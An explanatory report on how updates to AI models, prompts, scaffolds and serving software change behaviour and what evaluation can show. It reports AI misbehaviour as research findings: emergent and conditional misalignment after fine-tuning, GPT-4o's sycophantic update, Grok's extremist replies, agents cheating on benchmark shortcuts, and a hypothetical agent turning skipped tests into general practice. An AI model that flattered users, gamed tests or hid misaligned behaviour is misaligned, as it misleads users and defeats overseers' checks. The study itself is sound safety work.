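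Type approval is harder to apply to cars already on the road because it developed mainly as a check on new ones. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise their laws so that makers could extend an approval or obtain a new one for registered cars. The 01 series of amendments, a later version of Regulation 156, also covers updates to registered cars. According to a UN document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a maker that updates registered cars needs an identification number for every type approval it assesses, unless it plans no updates for the system that approval covers.

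UN negotiators were still working on the details in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs describes a May proposal to add software identification to 13 UN regulations, including those on automated lane-keeping and driver assistance. It would let makers apply for new approvals that distinguish the software in registered cars from the software in new ones. In April, a UN task force reviewed the software requirements in the separate rules for automated driving systems. Even under those rules, someone must still decide whether an update fits the existing approval.

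Negotiators also disagreed about who should check a maker's update process. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the process and another had approved the maker's vehicle, which made enforcement difficult. It proposed that the same authority do both. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities, since a single update process covers the whole company.

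### Whether machine-learned components must be frozen

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. According to a passage quoted by Unmanned Airspace, the maker of a learned AI component can provide the safety evidence during design and validation, and the FAA then accepts the component. Learning AI needs a different method because it could adapt in ways that weaken its "original safety profile", according to the agency, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

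The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started from a similar position. Its first guidance, in December 2021, covered models that developers had trained offline and frozen by the time of approval. Neither agency has a final rule requiring every model to be frozen, but both describe the approval process most clearly for models that stay fixed in service.

In guidance from March 2024, EASA said it would not initially accept machine-learned components, even with frozen weights, if they contained items at the two highest levels of criticality, where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It had little operating experience with such components and did not yet know how developers could meet some of the hardest objectives. For models trained without labelled examples, it would accept only a much lower level of criticality.

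EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, EASA also released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A developer can train such a model in a simulator and then freeze it, so the guidance does not necessarily mean that EASA would let a model learn in flight.

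A maker can still improve a frozen model by training a new version on the ground. But the new weights change the approved design, so the maker has to show again that the component is safe. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) includes configuration control in the evidence it expects and warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. The friendlier assistant would also count as learned AI under the FAA's definition, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. If it were part of an aircraft, its maker would need approval for version 4.2 before anyone flew with that version.

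## How far a change to the weights spreads through a model's behaviour

The engineers who changed the aircraft's low-fuel warning could keep most of their old test results because they had traced which code the change could affect. The developer of the friendlier assistant cannot do the same for version 4.2, because the weights that fine-tuning changed to make the assistant warmer also produce its refusals, medical advice and code.

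### Why no behaviour traces to particular weights

Every request to a language model passes through the same layers, which have no separate blocks of weights for refusals and tone. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout these layers, and even a small adapter adds its changes to layers that process every request.

Suppose a toy model has three weights, a, b and s. Its warmth is a + s and its readiness to refuse is b − s. Training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on warmth, so raising warmth by 1 adds 0.5 to both a and s. Readiness to refuse then falls by 0.5, although no training example involved a refusal. An engineer could predict this from the two formulas, but nobody has such formulas for a real model, in which billions of weights contribute to both behaviours.

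*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes this problem as "changing anything changes everything". If the values of one input to a model change, retraining may alter the weight the model gives to every other input. This is a good reason to test widely after an update, but it doesn't help predict which behaviours will change or by how much. Experiments on language models have since measured some of these side effects.

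### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary datasets of instructions and helpful answers. They made one pass through each dataset and compared how often the models gave harmful answers before and after.

| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
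|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images | 0% | 18.8% |

Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories that worsened most. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still more than three times the rate before fine-tuning.

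Later researchers tried to find out which harmless training examples make a model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the weights during training and links the loss of safety to small changes that add up in a dangerous direction. Filters for harmful content can miss these examples because their text contains nothing harmful.

Choosing training examples carefully only partly protects a model's safeguards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an experiment that used 100 harmless examples. In one set-up, avoiding examples that pulled the weights strongly against safety training reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 83.0% to 54.2%. Even with the least conflicting examples, the rate stayed above 52% in every set-up.

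### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaws.

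Afterwards, the model sometimes advised users to electrocute themselves or recommended violence as a quick way to get money. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 others. The team had picked the eight because they produced interesting behaviour, but had registered the 48 in advance, so 6% is the better guide to how often the model gave misaligned answers.

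Betley's team also trained control models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither kind of training produced the effect, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025). This suggested that the affected model had learned something from the deception as well as from the code.

The effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each on secure and insecure code in two separate runs. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

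*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports the effect in newer large models too. Alignment scores fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B after each was trained on insecure code.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models after training on 13 datasets. It scored each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse, so a rise in deception from 20% to 60% would be half of the remaining 80 points and score 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8's low score may partly reflect its unusual design, since the adapter could not change some of the main components in 48 of its 64 layers.

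Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. These results may be compatible, because the first came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters and the largest model in the second study had 70 billion.

A developer who repeated only Betley's eight questions, which give a single misalignment score, could also miss a substantial change. After training on insecure code, the eight models' average rate of misaligned answers to those questions was zero, but their average score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on the questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

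### Predicting which answers will change

Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens that character and the rest of its behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by finding the relevant pattern in a model's activations before the model becomes misaligned.

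Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the effect depends more on the training data. For each test question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training data. Questions closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking.

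When Li and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to act evil, harmfulness did not consistently depend on distance in this way. They concluded that fine-tuning had done something other than switch on a general evil character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

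This method is the closest thing so far to change impact analysis for weights. The developer of the friendlier assistant could measure which requests are closest to the friendly-chat data and test those most heavily. But Li's team averaged its results over groups of up to 20 questions, so individual answers are probably harder to predict. Distance also didn't predict what happened when the team paraphrased a question or added random text to it. The training data in these experiments was deliberately bad, so the method may not work for an update meant only to change an assistant's tone.

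Emergent misalignment may depend partly on superficial features of the data. When Li's team rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to such features. Further training appeared to reverse the misalignment quickly, but much of that apparent speed disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

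### Remedies that can hide the problem

Stopping training earlier can limit emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. Customers cannot save such copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead cut the size of its training steps to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

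Early stopping worked less well when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on this data became misaligned on the main test, and none learned 90% of the task before that happened. A model may also have changed slightly even when the measured difference isn't statistically significant.

Another remedy is to train the damaged model on good examples. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in GPT-4o to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well.

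A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a request resembles the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

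The researchers saw the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with helpful conversations in the training data. When insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under the usual test, but 25.0% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Further training on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations did not remove this conditional behaviour from models first trained on insecure code.

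Dubiński and colleagues found that even training on the "educational" insecure code, one of the original controls, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test questions included cues from the training data. An evaluation of version 4.2 should therefore include harmful requests written in the style of the friendly-chat dataset.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows that an unwanted change can pass tests even at a company with far more resources than most researchers have. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the previous May, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, developers often test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it for release.

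The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

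The combined model did well in OpenAI's tests of its abilities and behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

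Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over these impressions and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the update had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

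In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when other results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

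OpenAI wrote these accounts itself within days of the rollback, and they do not include an experiment that separates the effects of the individual changes. They are still evidence against approving an update just because each part passed its own test. Version 4.2 has a similar weakness, since its developer used a reward model to select the warmest conversations for training.

### Updates with small or local effects

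Many fine-tuning runs do much less damage. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on good answers to the same prompts. These control models' scores for bad behaviour hardly changed. Wang's team likewise found that GPT-4o did not become misaligned after training on secure code or correct advice.

A change that damages one behaviour does not always damage others. Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 cases in which training on insecure code had reduced general alignment or truthfulness, but it had reduced both in only five of them. In the fish-recipe experiment, the model remained as accurate as the original on a standard test of truthfulness that did not mention fish.

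These control models held up much better than the ones Qi and colleagues trained on harmless data, and neither study shows why. Qi's team used older models and general instructions, while Domingues' team used newer models and good answers to prompts from particular subjects. Wang's team found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten training steps on harmless human-written data. A developer can therefore hope that a routine update will have limited effects, but can't assume so just because the training data is harmless.

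### Comparing the internals of two models

Behavioural tests cover only the questions someone thought to ask. Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after an update, a method called model diffing. Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret.

The team ran GPT-4o on the same questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active they had become. It then strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model to see whether this caused misalignment. Ten features had especially strong effects, and weakening them in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. The most influential, which the team called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

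The change in this feature separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from the aligned ones. It also gave an early warning, as the feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and had compared models after brief fine-tuning. But when they ranked features using only the training data, without the misalignment questions, the toxic feature and three related ones were still in the top 100. A developer might therefore find a suspicious change without knowing exactly what to test for, but would still have to work out what the change did.

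A warning sign found after one update may not apply to another. Li's team identified a direction in the activations associated with misalignment after training on insecure code. When they removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the direction they had found in the medical model itself reduced the rate to 1.3%. Rao and colleagues also found that changes in the adapter weights previously linked to misalignment did not consistently follow the model's behaviour during training.

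Comparing a model's internals before and after an update can show a developer where to look, and can catch a change that ordinary tests miss. But even if none of the known warning features activate, the update may have changed something that nobody has learned to recognise.

### Certified bounds on an update

A mathematical guarantee would be stronger evidence. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region around a model's current weights in which its accuracy on an old task cannot fall below a chosen minimum. Any update that stays in the region keeps the guarantee, whatever data or training method produced it.

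Suppose a hate-speech classifier has one weight, equal to 2. It multiplies this by a number representing a post and labels the post hateful if the result is above 5. A hateful post represented by 3 gives 6, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the weight is allowed to vary from 1.8 to 2.4, the result stays between 5.4 and 7.2 and the label doesn't change. If retraining later changed the weight to 1.5, the method would move it to 1.8, the nearest allowed value.

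A real network has many weights, so the method gives each one a range. Together, the ranges form a box. The method works through the network layer by layer to bound the worst result that any combination of weights in the box could give. It then looks for the largest box T that satisfies

average error with weights θ′ ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T,

where δ is the highest error the developer will accept. An error limit of 10%, for example, guarantees at least 90% accuracy.

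The old task's test data is only a sample, so the guarantee also needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires the calculated worst-case error to be about 3.9 percentage points below the limit. The guarantee covers average accuracy on similar data, so individual answers can still change.

The experiments used small networks or small parts of larger ones. For handwritten digits, the researchers certified a network with two convolutional layers and one other layer. For photographs, they used the larger ResNet18 but updated only its final layer after the first task. In the language experiments, they trained a single layer to classify hate speech or sentiment from the outputs of existing language models, whose weights stayed frozen. They did not certify the open-ended answers of a chat assistant.

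Calculating the bounds takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally, though the search for a good box repeats the calculation many times. Lost flexibility can be a bigger drawback. In one digit experiment, a network confined to the basic box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Using sample data from that task to choose a better box raised average accuracy to 73%. In the language experiments, the restriction sometimes reduced accuracy on the new task slightly and sometimes did no harm.

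The bounds also become looser as networks get deeper and wider. To keep a guarantee for a deep network, the method may have to allow almost no change in the early layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that the method could in principle apply to models of any size, but acknowledge that useful guarantees for large models need careful design. For the friendlier assistant, the most practical use today would be on a classifier that screens its answers, if the classifier were a small trained layer on top of a frozen model.

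### Claims a developer can support today

For version 4.2, the developer could support several limited claims about what the update left alone. The evidence would have to match each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses a given set of harmful requests about as often as before | The same test on both versions, with the same judge and enough requests | Refusals of different requests, or of the same requests in another style |
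| The friendly answers did no more damage than neutral ones would have | A control model that received the same training with neutral answers | Behaviours outside the test, and damage common to both models |
| Known warning features are no more active | A comparison of both versions' activations on the same prompts | Behaviour linked to features that nobody has identified |
| A retrained classifier keeps at least 90% accuracy on its old task | A certificate covering its new weights | Individual decisions, and accuracy on different kinds of posts |
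| Only the assistant's tone changed | No available method could establish this | Any behaviour the developer did not test |

The developer could make the first claim more convincing by testing the assistant on requests that resemble the friendly-chat data and on requests that are very different from it. Some should come in the middle of a warm, personal conversation, where a conditional change would be most likely to appear. Hands-on testers should also be able to delay the release if the assistant seems wrong in a way the scores don't capture.

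## Changes that leave the weights alone

The friendlier assistant's new system prompt and code-running tool leave its weights unchanged, but changes like these have sometimes altered a system's behaviour or abilities about as much as a new model would.

### System prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain three changes to the instructions of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could read the prompt, and several spotted the new line. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin said the company removed it once people had pointed it out, and that he was glad the prompts were open.

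At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about HBO's name changes or a baseball player's salary. xAI did not name the person responsible. It said the change had "circumvented" its code review for prompts, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had reversed the change by the evening of 15 May, but did not say exactly when.

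xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

These measures did not prevent a worse incident in July. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepared Grok's input, and the update added obsolete instructions to the prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said no other service that used its Grok models was affected.

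xAI tested the instructions separately and traced the behaviour to three of them. Grok was instructed not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. None of these instructions mentioned Hitler, but when a thread contained extremist posts, matching the tone meant producing more extremist content.

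xAI said the code update had added these instructions unintentionally, so a review that covered only prompt edits could easily have missed them. The software developer Simon Willison also found that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts, so publication hadn't revealed it either. He recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live, because the manual process was clearly inadequate.

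Developers also use prompts to fix safety problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its own chat app, and planned to address it in training for later models. Businesses that use the model through the API write their own prompts, so they may not get the improvement.

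### Safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. When Fable's cyber classifier detects such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. On tasks such as developing exploits, Mythos scores far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable scores about the same as Opus 4.8. For cybersecurity, switching off the classifier therefore has roughly the same effect as installing a much more capable model.

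Anthropic states in the system card whether it used Mythos or Fable for each evaluation. Mythos's results show what the weights can do, while Fable's show what a member of the public would get.

At launch on 9 June, Fable also had a safeguard against helping competitors build frontier models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the safeguard weakened Fable's answers to requests on topics such as the infrastructure for training large models, without notifying the user. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers complained, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, the system card described a fallback to an Opus model instead.

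Anthropic had disclosed the hidden safeguard in its 319-page system card, but a user could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. An outside tester measuring how well Fable could help with AI research might therefore have underestimated the model.

According to the original wording, quoted in Willison (2026), the methods could include prompt changes, steering vectors (which push a model's activations in a chosen direction) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually means adding a small adapter like those used in the subliminal learning experiments. A provider can switch an adapter on for selected requests, so a customer who knows the hash of the main weights may still not know which weights produced an answer.

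### Scaffolds and tools

Most measurements of scaffolds come from coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem in a real software project. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on the benchmark's leaderboard that used the same model with different scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 78 tasks, or 15.6 percentage points. When teams resubmitted the same scaffold with the same model, the median gap between submissions was 5.4 points.

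One team's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The team had probably improved its scaffold, but part of the gain could have come from a change in the model, because Anthropic released two snapshots under that name. The leaderboard comparison also can't separate the effect of a scaffold from the skill and effort of the team that built it.

Other comparisons show similar effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with xAI's own scaffold than with SWE-agent, a public one. On a set of tasks from the software company Vercel, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%, so more tools don't always help.

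The gaps are smaller for some newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.6% with a public scaffold and 80.9% in Anthropic's own tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 76.2% in a similar comparison.

In a more controlled experiment, the scaffold made little difference to success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks with each of three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task itself. This corresponds roughly to a typical shift in the success rate of at most 3 percentage points for the scaffold and at most 8 for the model.

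But the scaffold could greatly change how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model used. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, so someone with a fixed token budget could solve about twice as many tasks with the first.

These results are compatible if most competent scaffolds perform similarly but a poorly suited one can lower a model's performance. The effect also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent the ranking of models stays when the scaffold changes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The figure was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and 0.151 for a test of web browsing, though both estimates are uncertain.

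Small tests can exaggerate the effect of changing a model's scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score on simulated customer service by up to 0.267. The test had only 15 tasks, so that is a difference of four tasks, and noise from running each task only once could account for about two of them.

A scaffold may affect what an agent can do more than whether it behaves honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine learning tasks that include shortcuts for raising the score without doing the job properly. When the researchers moved two models from their makers' scaffolds to a shared one, GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant.

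A capability evaluation that uses a weak scaffold underestimates what the model can do. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 42%. If a customer's scaffold adds 15 points, the model reaches 57% and crosses the threshold, although the developer has changed nothing. The developer can reduce this risk by testing with several strong scaffolds and using the highest score, but would have to test again when someone builds a better one.

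*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends using several scaffolds to judge a model, but treating the scaffold as part of the system when judging a deployed product. The evaluators should therefore test version 4.2 of the friendlier assistant with the code-running tool that customers will get, and also with stronger tools that a business might add.

### Bugs in the serving software

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced this to three bugs, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

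From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially about 0.8%, were misrouted to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers caused many more to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share never exceeded 0.18%.

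The second bug came from a wrong setting on some servers that used Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The third bug was in a compiler, and it sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which word was most probable. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related fault. They removed it on 26 August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had hidden. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

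Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could examine. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Mike Hearn, a developer quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code directly. Such a test might have caught the missing word even if nobody had noticed that the answers were worse.

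### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes, which did not affect the API.

| Change | Dates in effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, but slightly worse ones in internal tests |
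| A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The agent repeated itself and lost track of why it had made its edits |
| A new line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem. It found the drop only after running more evaluations and removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find it. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like normal variation.

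Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it also promised a period of observation and a gradual rollout.

The lower reasoning effort was deliberate, and users could reverse it, but most kept the default. An evaluation at high effort would therefore have overstated what most users got in March. But the highest setting isn't always the best. As with Gemini 4 Neon on the visual reasoning test, Fable 5 did better at high effort than at maximum on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also reports that the median failed attempt was 1.6 to 2.0 times as long as the median successful one.

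OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team attributed the complaints to several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour rather than a single large cause. New features such as compaction, which shortens the record of a long session, contributed to some of these.

These accounts show that a served model can become noticeably worse for weeks while its weights stay the same and its maker's tests look normal. They are all about the quality of answers, so they aren't evidence that a bug weakened refusals.

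### Quantisation

Quantisation is a borderline case because it changes the stored weights without training. A four-bit number can take only 16 values. If those values were 0.1 apart, a host would store a weight of 0.537 as 0.5. Many of these rounding errors cancel out, but the rest can shift the model's scores for possible answers.

Suppose a model scores refusing a request at 2.00 and complying at 1.95, and always chooses the higher score. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.04 and raises the second by 0.04, the model will comply. If the scores had been 5 and 1, the same errors would have made no difference. Rounding is therefore most likely to change answers to borderline requests, and a test that contains only blatantly harmful requests could miss the effect.

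The size of the effect depends on the model, the number format and the method of rounding. To measure it, a tester should send the same requests to both versions and count the changes in each direction. Comparing only the overall refusal rates isn't enough, because the rate could stay at 98% even if the model now answers several requests it used to refuse. Abraham and Bucknall found that few hosts disclose the number format, so customers often can't make this comparison.

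### Memory and learning during use

If a model learned from its users, an evaluation of its frozen weights would soon describe only its starting point. In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a coding assistant learns from users' reactions. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, though nobody has attacked it. If its refusal rate started at 98% and fell by 0.3 percentage points each week, a test of 100 requests would be unlikely to detect any one week's change, but after six months the rate would be about 90%.

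Testing the assistant continuously would create another problem, because it might learn from the tests how to pass them. The initiative suggests logging what a model has learned and limiting how far it may drift before someone must evaluate it again. It acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

Memory is different because it leaves the weights alone. The initiative points out that a developer can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from its weights. Chen and colleagues show why deletion may not be enough for an agent that builds on its memories. They describe an agent at step t as

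A<sub>t</sub> = (Θ<sub>t</sub>, M<sub>t</sub>, T<sub>t</sub>, W<sub>t</sub>),

where Θ is the weights, M the memory, T the tools and skills, and W the workflows. After a task, the agent proposes changes to these parts, selects one and saves it. Even if Θ never changes, the agent that starts the next task may differ from the one that evaluators tested.

For example, a user with an urgent deadline might allow a coding agent to skip some tests. The agent writes a note that skipping tests saves time, later turns the note into a general procedure, and then follows that procedure while working on a payment system. The original note was accurate and harmless, and deleting it would leave the procedure in place.

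Chen and colleagues argue that a change's past success does not justify using it more widely. They cite research in which experience from harmless tasks made both web agents and embodied agents less safe. They want evaluators to follow an agent through a series of tasks, remove a bad entry, let the agent continue, and check that the behaviour it caused doesn't return.

Few if any leading models seem to update their weights continuously. In January 2026 the Oxford initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, and in October Chen and colleagues still described the weights of deployed language models as typically fixed. Developers do train on user data, but they release the results as separate updates, such as the five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year. The initiative notes that developers disclose little about how often they do this, so outsiders can't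 reliably say which smaller products retrain daily or weekly. Memory, however, is already in ordinary use. ChatGPT can recall a user's name from an earlier conversation, for instance, so the information it uses can change from one chat to the next.

### Risk and visibility

The table lists the layers roughly in order of how much a change to each could alter risk. The order is a judgement, since no common scale measures hacking ability, hateful replies and garbled text.

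| Layer | How much a change can alter risk | How visible a change is |
|---|---|---|
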